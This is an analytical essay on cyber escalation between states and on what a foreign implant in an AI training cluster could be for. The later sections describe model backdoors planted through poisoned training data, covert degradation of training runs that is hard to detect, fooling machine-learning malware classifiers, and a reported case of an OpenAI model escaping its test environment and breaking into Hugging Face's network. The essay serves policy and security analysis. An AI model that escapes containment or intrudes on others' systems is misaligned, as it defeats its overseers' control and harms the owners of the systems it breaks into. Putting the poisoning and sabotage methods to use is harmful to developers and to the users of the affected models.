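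American officials had reasons to fear more than spying. According to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026), the Justice Department said that the company's clients included both China's civilian intelligence agency and its military. Officials also used the language of war, with one speaking of "going on the offensive" and another of "taking the fight" to the hackers. But they announced a court-approved seizure of some web addresses, and China replied with its accusation about the time centre.

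This is a reason to be careful with the "cyber war" remark about Russia's Moonlight Maze operation. Officials do talk about intrusions in military terms, but when they did so in August 2026, the response was very restrained.

The next set of break-ins was potentially more alarming. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report of 4 December. American officials believed that hackers tied to China were most likely behind breaches of systems that the CIA and FBI use. The Agriculture Department was probably another victim. The hackers used Artex, a tool that directs AI agents to carry out steps that once needed a person. Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers break in several times in quick succession.

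According to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026), officials and specialists initially saw the breaches largely as an early sign of a rapidly worsening threat. The FBI had already issued an advisory about Artex in November. The significance of the breaches remained unclear, so officials may not yet have known whether they had reason to escalate.

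AI hacking tools like Artex could make a future crisis more dangerous. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that sells offensive hacking, told Nextgov that these tools give up stealth and depth for speed. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that a target that easily discovers an intrusion may think the intruder did not take the time to hide because it meant to use the intrusion immediately. A hurried AI spying operation could therefore look more like the start of an attack than a careful human one would.

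The public record may also leave out some escalation. Healey and Jervis note that President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom in 2018 to carry out cyberattacks, including on Iranian infrastructure. Later Iranian or Russian attacks may have been reprisals, but researchers would have no way of knowing.

### Escalation within cyberspace

There is more evidence of escalation if the term includes more and bolder hacking. After discovering Moonlight Maze, the United States hacked into Russian computers to learn more about it. Iran's hackers had mostly targeted dissidents before Stuxnet, and afterwards Iran rushed to build and use its own cyber weapons.

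Healey and Jervis see a steady rise in cyber conflict over four decades. The main US military cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and many other countries set up similar commands. Hackers also used familiar techniques more daringly. In 2008 Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns, apparently just to collect intelligence. In 2016 Russia hacked emails and released them to influence the election.

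An obvious objection is that intrusions increased simply because there were more computers to attack and defend. Healey and Jervis reply that the people involved repeatedly cite the other side's actions to justify their own stronger measures. This only partly answers the objection because, as Slayton points out, an agency that wants a bigger budget also has reason to blame a foreign rival. Still, the evidence that intrusions lead to more intrusions is fairly good, and much better than the evidence that they lead to war.

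### War games and surveys

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with experiments. In the exchange by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay cites 2017 research by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, which used a series of war games with American civilian policymakers and military personnel. The players were unwilling to use cyber operations early in a crisis because they thought them too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective.

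Lindsay treats the games as evidence against escalation, and they do suggest that leaders would hesitate to launch a cyberattack. But the players hesitated partly because they expected the other side to be alarmed, which is roughly what Buchanan predicts. The result also concerns the decision to hack, so it does not show what players would do after finding an intruder in their own networks.

Sarah Kreps and Schneider surveyed Americans about retaliation. They described attacks that did the same damage, such as destroying a power plant, but varied whether the attacker used hacking, conventional weapons, or nuclear weapons. Healey and Jervis report that respondents were much less willing to retaliate with force when the attacker had used hacking. Kreps and Schneider concluded that there is a "firebreak", a clear line that people are reluctant to cross, between cyber conflict and physical conflict.

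This is useful evidence that people do not judge an attack by its damage alone. But ordinary Americans would not decide how to respond, and Chinese or Russian leaders might react differently. The respondents also knew what had happened, whereas a government that finds an implant has to guess what might happen, and its worst-case guess could be more frightening than one ruined power plant.

Healey and Jervis, however, argue that a foreign government may be more tempted to try a destructive cyberattack if it believes that Americans will shrug it off. An article in War on the Rocks describes how Western governments could misjudge the risk in a similar way. Leaders who think a no-fly zone is too dangerous might approve a cyber operation instead because they assume Russia would not respond with its armed forces, and they could be wrong.

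Some sceptics have claimed more than these studies can support. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) treats cyber operations as a way for great powers to step back from a confrontation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, objected that this extrapolated from studies that were not designed to test whether hacking calms a military crisis. The Atlantic Council later published a similar criticism in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022).

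### The Durham study

Carly Beckerman of Durham University rejects the dilemma most directly, in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* (2022). Beckerman argues that states arm against capabilities they can compare with their own. A cyberattack does not reveal the full extent of a rival's abilities or intentions, so it gives other states nothing definite to match and does not start a new arms race. Beckerman also examines how leaders make decisions and how their societies influence them, and concludes that cyberattacks are unlikely to create new tensions at that level either.

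Beckerman illustrates the argument with Shamoon, the program that wiped computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012. Saudi Arabia and Iran were bitter rivals already fighting through proxies, so this seemed as likely a place as any for a cyberattack to start a war, but the Iranian attack did not start one. Beckerman relied on an illustration because, as of 2022, there was no case of a cyberattack between states escalating to physical conflict to compare it with.

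The study is narrower than its conclusion sounds. Beckerman sets aside escalation within cyberspace, where the evidence for Buchanan's argument is strongest, and counts both spying and sabotage as "cyber warfare". Grouping them is reasonable for asking whether hacking in general causes wars, but it leaves out the confusion between the two that Buchanan thinks is dangerous. Also, Shamoon had already done its damage when Saudi Arabia had to respond, so there was no coming attack to prevent.

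The claim that states cannot respond to what they cannot measure is also doubtful, because in Jervis's theory, states that cannot tell what a rival's weapons are for tend to assume the worst. Beckerman allows one exception: cyber operations that threaten a foreign leader's political survival may be unexpectedly provocative. This exception could matter a lot, since a leader might well fear being forced from office over a long blackout.

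### Why peacetime calm says little about a crisis

The best reply to the sceptics comes from Jason Healey, one of about two dozen defenders in the US military's first cyber command in 1998, and Robert Jervis, who had set out the four cases of the security dilemma forty years before their reply. They accept that hacking has so far worked as a "pressure release" that lets states hurt each other without killing anyone. But they think this depends on conditions that held after the Cold War, when the great powers mostly wanted to avoid fighting each other.

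Healey and Jervis describe three ways the calm could end. Hacking could become so aggressive that it sparks a crisis of its own. A crisis over something else could make governments willing to take risks with hacking that they would normally avoid. And once war seems likely, each side could be tempted to launch its cyberattacks first, because surprise makes them more effective and because the other side might at any moment fix the vulnerability an attack depends on. Healey and Jervis call this last change the "escalation inversion", because the same tools that calmed earlier disputes now hasten a war.

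A simple calculation helps to show why the same implant could be harmless in one year and dangerous in another. Let W be the cost of a war, and w the chance that war will come even if the target waits. Let q be the chance that the implant is for attack, and d the extra loss the target would suffer if the intruder used it first. If the target strikes, it gets a war for certain, at a cost of W. If it waits, its expected cost is w × (W + q × d). Assuming that a strike would remove the danger from the implant, the target does better to strike when

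w > W / (W + q × d).

Suppose a successful surprise cyberattack would make the war 50 percent more damaging, so that d is half of W. If the target thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the implant is meant for attack, it should strike only when it considers war at least 95 percent likely. If it is certain that the implant is meant for attack, the threshold falls to 67 percent.

In peacetime, when the chance of war is perhaps a few percent, even certainty about the intruder's purpose would not justify a strike. We should therefore expect governments to respond calmly to peacetime intrusions whether or not Buchanan is right about crises. In a severe crisis, the difference between 67 and 95 percent could decide whether a government attacks, so misreading the implant would matter much more.

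The calculation also gives sceptics some support, because a discovered implant makes a strike worthwhile only for a government that already thinks war is likely. Lawrence Freedman, a British scholar of war quoted by Healey and Jervis, argues that hackers cannot occupy territory, so a state that begins a war with a surprise cyberattack still has to work out how to win it against a victim who will fight back even while struggling to restore power. A sensible leader might conclude that d is small. But Jim Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a war with attacks in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

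A record without escalation is also weaker evidence when it covers few cases. None of the almost 200 attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' database by 2018 had led to a physical strike. If each had an independent 1.5 percent chance of doing so, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of seeing no strikes, so the peacetime risk is probably lower than that. If only three of the attacks had come to light during a great-power crisis, each could have had as much as a 63 percent chance of leading to a strike, and there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none did.

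Even three may be too many. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States had not had a political crisis of the right kind with China or Russia since those countries acquired cyber weapons in the mid-2000s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came closer, and it supports the sceptics, since Russia apparently did not use its access to American infrastructure. But the United States was not fighting in that war, and neither government had to decide what to do about an implant while expecting the other to attack within days.

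Lindsay seems to accept much of this. Healey and Jervis quote an article in which Lindsay and Erik Gartzke describe cyberwar as a limited tool in most situations but "incredibly destabilizing in rare situations".

### Whether China and the United States see the danger

How a government handles its own intrusions gives some idea of how seriously it takes the risk of escalation. A secret order that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant to collect intelligence. President Trump gave commanders more freedom in 2018. By then Cyber Command had concluded that its more active approach would not bring retaliation above the threshold of armed conflict.

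Chinese military writers recognize that spying and attack are technically almost the same. A 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Science, which Buchanan and Cunningham quote, says an operator can turn one into the other by pressing a key. But the book also says cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to trigger a crisis or a war.

Buchanan and Cunningham think Chinese officers probably had not considered the risk of escalation carefully, though the sources are old and incomplete. That would be worrying, because an officer who does not expect spying to alarm the United States has little reason to hold back during a crisis. If the officers had instead studied the risk and found it small, the evidence could support the sceptics.

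In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Adam Segal expects the American and Chinese governments to accept cyber espionage as a permanent part of their relationship. That should keep the discovery of a routine intrusion from causing much trouble. But Segal also thinks China may use more disruptive attacks in a crisis to send a message or deter its opponent, and that these could provoke a physical response. If American officials expect such attacks, they will find it harder to dismiss a Chinese implant as ordinary spying.

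### Nuclear command systems

An intrusion would be most frightening in the systems a government uses to control its nuclear weapons. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that fear of hacking could create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them, regardless of how well the hacking would work. A state could also mistake spying for an attack on its nuclear deterrent and believe that a nuclear conflict was starting when its rival only wanted information.

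A four-year project by American and Chinese researchers reached a similar view. Their Defense One article, *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), explains that malicious code can spread to places its creators did not intend. Hackers and nuclear forces also rarely work together, so the hackers may not realize how their actions look to the other side's nuclear commanders. The researchers concluded that the two countries could reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

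Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested the effects of this fear in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using a crisis war game with 580 players. They varied whether teams could hack the rival's nuclear command system and whether they knew that their own was vulnerable. The vulnerable teams showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability led some players to give subordinates launch authority in advance or to automate the decision. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the rival, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

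The game is the best experimental evidence against Buchanan's last premise, because it tested the effect of fear where fear should be strongest. It is not conclusive, because knowing that a system has a weakness is less alarming than catching an intruder inside it, and players in a game do not risk their own cities. The game also suggests a danger that Buchanan's argument mostly leaves out, which is that an intruder who trusts its access too much may escalate first, even if the target stays calm. A target that gives junior officers launch authority because it fears hacking also makes accidental war more likely, without attacking anyone.

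### What would count against each side

Another year of peacetime intrusions without a war would be very weak evidence against Buchanan's premise. There would be good reason to doubt it if, during a serious military crisis between the United States and China, one found the other in its command networks and records later showed that its leaders had treated the discovery as ordinary spying. It would take several such cases to settle the question.

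The sceptics' case would be much weaker if records showed that leaders had moved an attack forward because of an intrusion. The records would have to show that, before finding the implant, the government had planned to wait. A strike soon after the discovery would not be enough, because the government might have wanted to attack anyway. Lindsay's argument depends on spies valuing their access, so it would also be weaker if a state gave up years of good intelligence to carry out sabotage early in a crisis.

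Researchers could use a war game to test the effect of discovering an intrusion, without waiting for a real crisis. They could give many teams the same scenario and tell a randomly chosen half that technicians had found a foreign implant in their military command network. If both halves used force equally often, it would be hard to argue that fear of an intrusion causes escalation. If the teams told about the implant used force more often, the researchers could repeat the game with added evidence that the intruder was only spying, and see whether the difference disappeared.

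## What an implant in an AI training cluster could be for

An intruder in a cluster that trains a leading AI model could be there to watch, steal, sabotage or use its chips for other work, and the access that serves one of these purposes often serves others. Investigators could read Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign in American infrastructure, as preparation for attack partly because a water company holds few secrets. They can't reason that way about a training cluster, because it holds secrets a rival would value highly and is also a machine the rival might want to stop.

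### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a group of thousands of linked AI chips that work on one calculation. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its performance. Each chip does part of the work and constantly exchanges results with others, so one faulty chip can hold up all the rest.

Every chip and server runs firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware and controls it at the lowest level. A management system assigns jobs to the chips, monitors them for failures and lets administrators control the machines remotely. A fast internal network connects the chips. Storage holds the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model that developers save so they can resume training after a failure. The power and cooling systems have their own controllers, much like those in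 a factory.

An intruder could hide in any of these parts, and some of them come from a rival's factories. Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), warn that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. China could compromise many of these components for surveillance or sabotage, and finding other suppliers would take years. An implant could therefore be in place before the owner switches the cluster on.

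Private companies own most of the clusters that train leading models, although governments own some supercomputers that can train AI. A developer may rent its chips from a cloud provider, and then each firm has only some of the records an investigator would want. Governments may know even less. Harris and Harris think China may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than the American government does. A company's engineers would probably be the first to find an implant. They know what is normal for their cluster but have little idea what a foreign government wants from it.

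| Purpose | Access the intruder needs | What the owner might see | What else the access could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a rival's progress | Job records, test results, staff messages | An ordinary account reading files | Choosing which training run to copy or sabotage, and when |
| Copy weights or methods | The storage that holds checkpoints and code | A very large transfer for weights, a small one for methods | Studying the model's weaknesses; altering checkpoints, if the account can change files |
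| Track export-controlled chips | Hidden code or hardware in a chip or server | Unexplained signals, or an unfamiliar part | Remote shutdown, if the device can receive commands and control the chip |
| Learn a model's weaknesses | A copy of the model, or a way to question it | Strange questions, or signs of theft | Fooling the model later |
| Borrow the chips | An account that can start jobs | Unexplained activity and higher bills | Slowing the owner's own training |
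| Halt training | The management system, power or cooling | Little until the halt, apart from the intrusion itself | Measuring how hard the cluster is working |
| Quietly degrade training | The data, the training code or the calculations | Disappointing results | Copying methods; planting hidden behaviour in the model |

### Watching and copying

Measuring progress is the purpose closest to the NSA's defensive intrusion against Chinese hackers. A government that fears a rival's AI may only want to know how far the rival has got. Satellite pictures and estimates of electricity use can help it judge the size of a cluster, but they reveal little about how capable the resulting model is. The developers' test results would be much more useful. They would also help a saboteur identify the one job that matters among the hundreds a company may be running.

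Stealing a model's weights is conspicuous because the files are so big. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to two terabytes, which would take nearly two days to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. An owner who monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing. Training methods are much easier to steal, since the important part of a new one may fit in a short document or in an employee's memory.

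An intruder has to read a model's files to copy it, and change them to damage it. Administrators often need to do both, so a stolen administrator's account usually allows both. An intruder's ability to change a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, much weaker than an actual change would be.

Theft can also come before sabotage. Harris and Harris describe a scenario that national security professionals considered a real possibility. An American company gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and China copies what it needs to reproduce the work. China then deniably sabotages the company's further efforts while Chinese companies complete the work themselves. This is speculation, and Harris and Harris want a much larger government role in protecting AI companies. But the sequence makes sense, because China would lose less by sabotaging the American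 work once it had a copy.

### Weaknesses and hidden behaviour

A state whose forces may one day face a rival's AI has a defensive reason to learn how that AI fails. The state may not need an intrusion to study a model already on sale. Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, points out in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) that anyone who can question a model and record its answers can train an imitation of it. An unreleased model is harder to study, because the state would need a copy or an account inside the company.

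A more ambitious intruder could try to add weaknesses to a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes "model sabotage", which makes a model less capable, from "model subversion", which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted coding model might write subtly insecure programs whenever it recognized that it was working for an American government contractor.

They see poisoned training data as the main route to subversion. They cite Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Developers collect much of their data from the public internet, so an attacker may be able to poison it without entering anyone's network.

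Even so, an intrusion would help the attacker get bad data past the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imaginary case in which Chinese operatives steal several engineers' passwords, study how the company filters its data and then publish material that will get through. If the company caught the operatives studying the filters, it would see them reading technical files and taking nothing else, and investigators would probably call that theft of trade secrets.

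### Tracking chips, and the H20 dispute

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, so it has a reason to find out where they end up. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing anonymous sources, that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips and servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. A tracker in a box reveals where the box is but cannot affect a training run. A tracker in a chip's firmware would worry the owner more, because it would need a way to send messages out, and if it could also receive them, somebody might use it to shut the chip down.

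China's internet regulator linked tracking and shutdown in this way on 31 July 2025, when it summoned the American chip company Nvidia over its H20 chip. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Didi Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted a ban on selling the chip.

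The regulator gave two reasons. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature, and American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. The lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, which would require "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling. Neither reason is evidence of a backdoor in the H20, because Nvidia could have the technology without having put it in the chip, and the bill had not passed Congress.

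An Nvidia spokesperson denied the charge, saying its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that such features should not exist. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA project that offered encryption with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let others tamper with the system.

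Nvidia had an interest in saying this, since it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. But its argument about kill switches is good, because a switch built to enforce export rules would also work for any hacker who learned how to trigger it. The denial could not settle the matter for China, because even an honest manufacturer would find it very hard to prove that a chip with billions of components contains nothing hidden.

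### Halting a training run

An intruder who controls the management system can stop a training run, and one who controls the power or cooling can stop the whole cluster. A state might want this ability for use in a war or as a threat. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, is a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

The owner would notice at once if training halted, and checkpoints would limit the damage. If the developers save a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop on the ninetieth day of training would erase at most an hour of work, though they would also need time to remove the intruder and restart. To do more harm, the attacker would have to destroy the checkpoints, including any offline copies, or damage equipment that takes a long time to replace.

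An implant's location is useful evidence of its purpose. An implant in the cooling controls is harder to explain as spying than one in the file storage, though a spy might still want it there, because readings from the power and cooling systems show how hard the cluster is working. Location helps investigators less when the implant is in the management system, since both a spy and a saboteur would want to be there.

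### Why quiet degradation is hard to prove

A patient attacker might prefer to let the training continue but make it go slightly wrong. The owner would see only disappointing results, which are common in AI research.

Training results vary partly by chance. Developers usually start the weights at random values and shuffle the data, so two runs of the same recipe can produce slightly different models. Developers also keep changing the recipe, and many changes don't help.

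Sabotage by an implant could also be mistaken for a hardware fault. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed most of the interruptions to hardware problems. Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, which is harder to notice. An engineer who finds a bad calculation will suspect a bad chip first and nearly always be right. Pleasants expects that tampering with a cluster's management system could also look like an engineering fault.

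Suppose, for illustration, that a model's test score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, and that sabotage lowers the score by one point. A single score one point below normal proves very little, because chance alone produces a score at least that low about one time in six. If the owner repeats the run four times, the standard deviation of the average falls to

1 / √4 = 0.5 points.

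If the owner averaged the results of four training runs, the average would be a full point low by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But a full-size run can occupy thousands of chips for months, so an owner is unlikely to do four of them to look for sabotage.

Four low scores would also prove only that something was wrong, since a programming mistake could lower all four too. To prove sabotage, the owner would have to find the altered code or data and show that an intruder had altered it on purpose.

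### What limits quiet degradation

Sabotage small enough to escape notice may gain an attacker little. If the attacker makes training 2 percent less efficient, a run that should take 100 days takes about 102. A 20 percent loss would add 25 days, which might matter in a close race, but the owner would be much more likely to notice.

Owners do have a baseline for their results. Harris and Harris note that models have improved steadily and predictably as developers used more computing power and data. Developers can therefore do small runs first, predict how the large one should go and investigate if it falls well short. They can also repeat part of a run on other machines and test checkpoints along the way. If they find a problem that began three weeks ago, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, though they lose three weeks of training and have to work out which checkpoint is the last good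 one.

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotaged models relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and standard tests. This is probably true of a model that is clearly worse than its predecessor, but sabotage is harder to detect in a new model that improves a little less than its developers had hoped. Finding out who caused a shortfall is also harder than detecting it. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to sabotage the AI systems that existed when they wrote, because AI was not yet central to weapons development, but they expected this to change as AI became more important.

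Small experiments may be a better target than the large training run. If a corrupted test makes a good idea look useless, the researchers may drop it and never learn that it worked. But small experiments take little compute to repeat, so a company can protect itself fairly well by rerunning surprising failures on separate machines.

### Fast16 and corrupted calculations

States have probably tried something like quiet degradation before. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne made public fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that mainly targeted software for high-precision calculations and changed the results (The Hacker News, 2026).

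Engineers can catch a wrong calculation by repeating it on another computer. Fast16 could spread through a network by itself, and the SentinelOne researchers think the attackers wanted to "produce equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". A second computer would then give the same wrong answer. Repeating a run therefore helps an AI company only if the other machines are free of the same implant.

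The program's existence is well established, since Reversemode (2026) independently analyzed the part of its code that targets physics simulations. Its authorship is less certain. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that leaked NSA material refers to fast16 and that SentinelOne found evidence that the United States may have developed it. Schneier (2026) is more confident in *Fast16 Malware*. He calls it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says the attackers used it against Iran. The evidence about the target is partly circumstantial. Iranian scientists had publicly acknowledged using LS-DYNA, a simulation program, and Reversemode thinks it plausible that Iran relied on such software for its nuclear work.

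Fast16 is good evidence that somebody built a tool to corrupt research calculations and that such a tool can stay out of public view for two decades. It is weaker evidence about AI training. A physics simulation has a correct answer, and a small error can ruin a design. Small errors in training often do little harm because later steps partly correct for them, so a saboteur would probably have to cause larger ones. But nobody knows in advance exactly what the finished weights should be, so the owner has no correct answer to check them against.

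### Intrusions into AI systems so far

A case Google found in September 2026 more closely resembles an implant in a training cluster in some ways. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google observed suspected activity by UNC6508, its name for a hacking group with suspected links to China, in cloud systems the group had broken into. The group was running open-weight AI models there, which anyone can download. This hid its instructions to the models from commercial AI companies, which monitor how customers use their products. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, adds that the models used the victims' computing power.

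In June, Google said the same group had also spied on American and Canadian research institutions, stealing data for more than a year. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports that the hackers wanted information on defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, among other things. By September, Google had observed the group targeting unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

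An owner who found this group in a cluster would struggle to tell whether it had come for the research or for the chips. If the group was running large jobs, it would also slow the owner's training, which could look like sabotage. Stolen computing power would not be clear evidence of a state attacker either. In April another attacker used an exposed access token to rent powerful chips at a victim's expense, and criminals have stolen companies' AI models and demanded money not to publish them.

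Harris and Harris make the much stronger claim that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. They rely heavily on interviews, including some with insiders who said that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The public incidents they list include deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data. These incidents are good evidence that China wants American AI secrets, but none involved an implant in a training cluster.

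None of the other cases is a publicly confirmed state implant in a cluster that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Nvidia denied the backdoor China suspected, Google found hackers in ordinary cloud systems, and fast16 predates modern AI. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that states have stayed out of such clusters, because a company that found an implant might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers, and a government might watch the intruder for a while before revealing that it knew.

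## Does the argument have more force for AI training clusters?

Buchanan's argument probably has more force for a training cluster than for most networks. A rival has stronger reasons to break in, and the owner has more to lose even if the intruder is only spying. How much more force it has depends largely on how big and lasting one expects leads in AI to be. If a lead could let one country dominate the others, a government that found an implant in its best cluster might not dare to wait for its investigators to finish. If leads stay small and temporary, the implant looks like industrial espionage, which governments have tolerated for decades.

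### Why a rival would want to look inside

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition over AI could set off an intense security dilemma. Some writers believe that the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world, and a state that thinks they might be right has to worry about how close its rival is. It can't easily find out, because AI tests are imprecise and often misleading. Governments can count planes and missiles, but two governments could look at the same AI models and disagree about who is ahead.

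Outsiders can see some of a rival's AI effort, mainly its chips, computing power and data centres. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these are unreliable guides to a rival's progress, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data can matter as much as more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed considerably less money and equipment than leading American ones. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and counting DeepSeek's chips alone would have given little warning of it.

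To learn about such an advance before its release, a spy needs access to the company's staff or computers. Buchanan's premise that a defender gains from intruding is therefore stronger for AI research than for ordinary hacking, where the NSA could get some of what it needed by reading internet traffic. By Arnold's count, at least a dozen American firms are working on leading models, so a nervous rival also has many networks to break into and many chances to get caught.

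So far, though, neither government seems very frightened. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts appear to see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The United States can also learn a good deal legally, because leading Chinese firms let anyone download many of their models. But a government that believes it is ahead still has reason to spy, because it will want to know when that stops being true, and it can learn little from a downloaded model about the one now in training.

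States will probably break in to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Google has already seen suspected Chinese hackers target unpublished AI research. The claim that fear of a breakthrough will make such hackers bolder is still a prediction.

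### Theft as the likeliest explanation

An implant in a cluster could be used to watch, copy or sabotage, often through the same administrator's account. Even spying that starts out as purely defensive is hard to keep that way. Arnold sees "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets that would let a state get there first, since a spy who wants to assess the rival's methods will probably end up reading them.

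This overlap follows from how clusters work, so it is one of the stronger reasons to think the argument has more force for them. But an owner who cannot prove an intruder's intent can still make a good guess. Judging by past intrusions, an AI company that always assumed theft would usually be right.

Ambiguity alone therefore adds little. The extra force has to come from the harm that theft does or from what sabotage would cost.

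### When copying a model is alarming in itself

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter on the article added that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it shrinks the leader's advantage. Learning that an intruder only wanted to copy files might therefore not reassure an AI company the way it would a power company.

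The loss from a stolen model is limited. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind at the time, so a perfect copy of the best American model would have saved China roughly six months, and the copy would have started to become outdated immediately. Stolen methods could be worth more because they also help with the next model.

*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) forecast a different reason to fear theft, which concerns machine-learning systems that defend networks, for example by deciding whether a file is malicious. The flaws in a trained model come from what it has learned, so developers can't patch them as they would in ordinary software. They have to retrain the model, which often closes one gap and opens another. One group of researchers broke 13 defences that others had thought effective.

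Learning such a flaw can be most of the work of an attack. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus product made by Cylance and found that its model strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. They added the strings to 384 malicious files, and the model passed 84 percent of them as harmless. (Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said it had fixed the flaw.)

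Skylight managed this with public information. An attacker facing a government's secret model would have to guess, or probe the model and risk alerting its defenders. Hoffman therefore expected attackers to break into the place where developers train the model, well before any attack. There they could copy the model and look for flaws at leisure, or plant one. In one experiment, researchers who tampered with 1 percent of the training data got a model to classify as safe 97 percent of the malicious files that carried their secret mark.

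Defenders would have a reason to break into the attacker's network too. If no model can resist every trick, it helps to know which tricks the rival has prepared. A state might also copy a rival's defensive model only to improve its own, while the rival feared that the intruder was looking for ways to defeat it.

Hoffman presented this as a possible worst case, which assumed that machine learning would deliver sophisticated automated defences and that the known ways of fooling it would keep working. Both assumptions look reasonable so far. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of AI agents. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can still manipulate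 the most advanced models.

Hoffman predicted that a state would break into a training environment to learn how to beat the model, but no such case is public. One reason may be that defenders now use general-purpose models, which anyone, including an attacker, can buy and query. The forecast applies best to unreleased models, which are the ones in training clusters.

Hoffman expected that better protection against manipulation would give defenders less reason to break in but give attackers more, because corrupting a model during its training might be the only way left to defeat it.

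### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Three well-known Americans have published a motive for sabotaging a training cluster. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

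Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons, and that no rival could trust its promise to hold back. They therefore expect capable states to threaten sabotage against any project that seems about to produce such a system. The activity they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A developer that reached this stage might turn a small lead into a huge one, or lose control of what it had built.

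The threats escalate. A state first spies on a rival's project to learn whether it is dangerous. It can then sabotage training runs covertly, move to open cyberattacks if the rival carries on, and finally strike the data centres physically. Each step is meant to show the rival that worse could follow.

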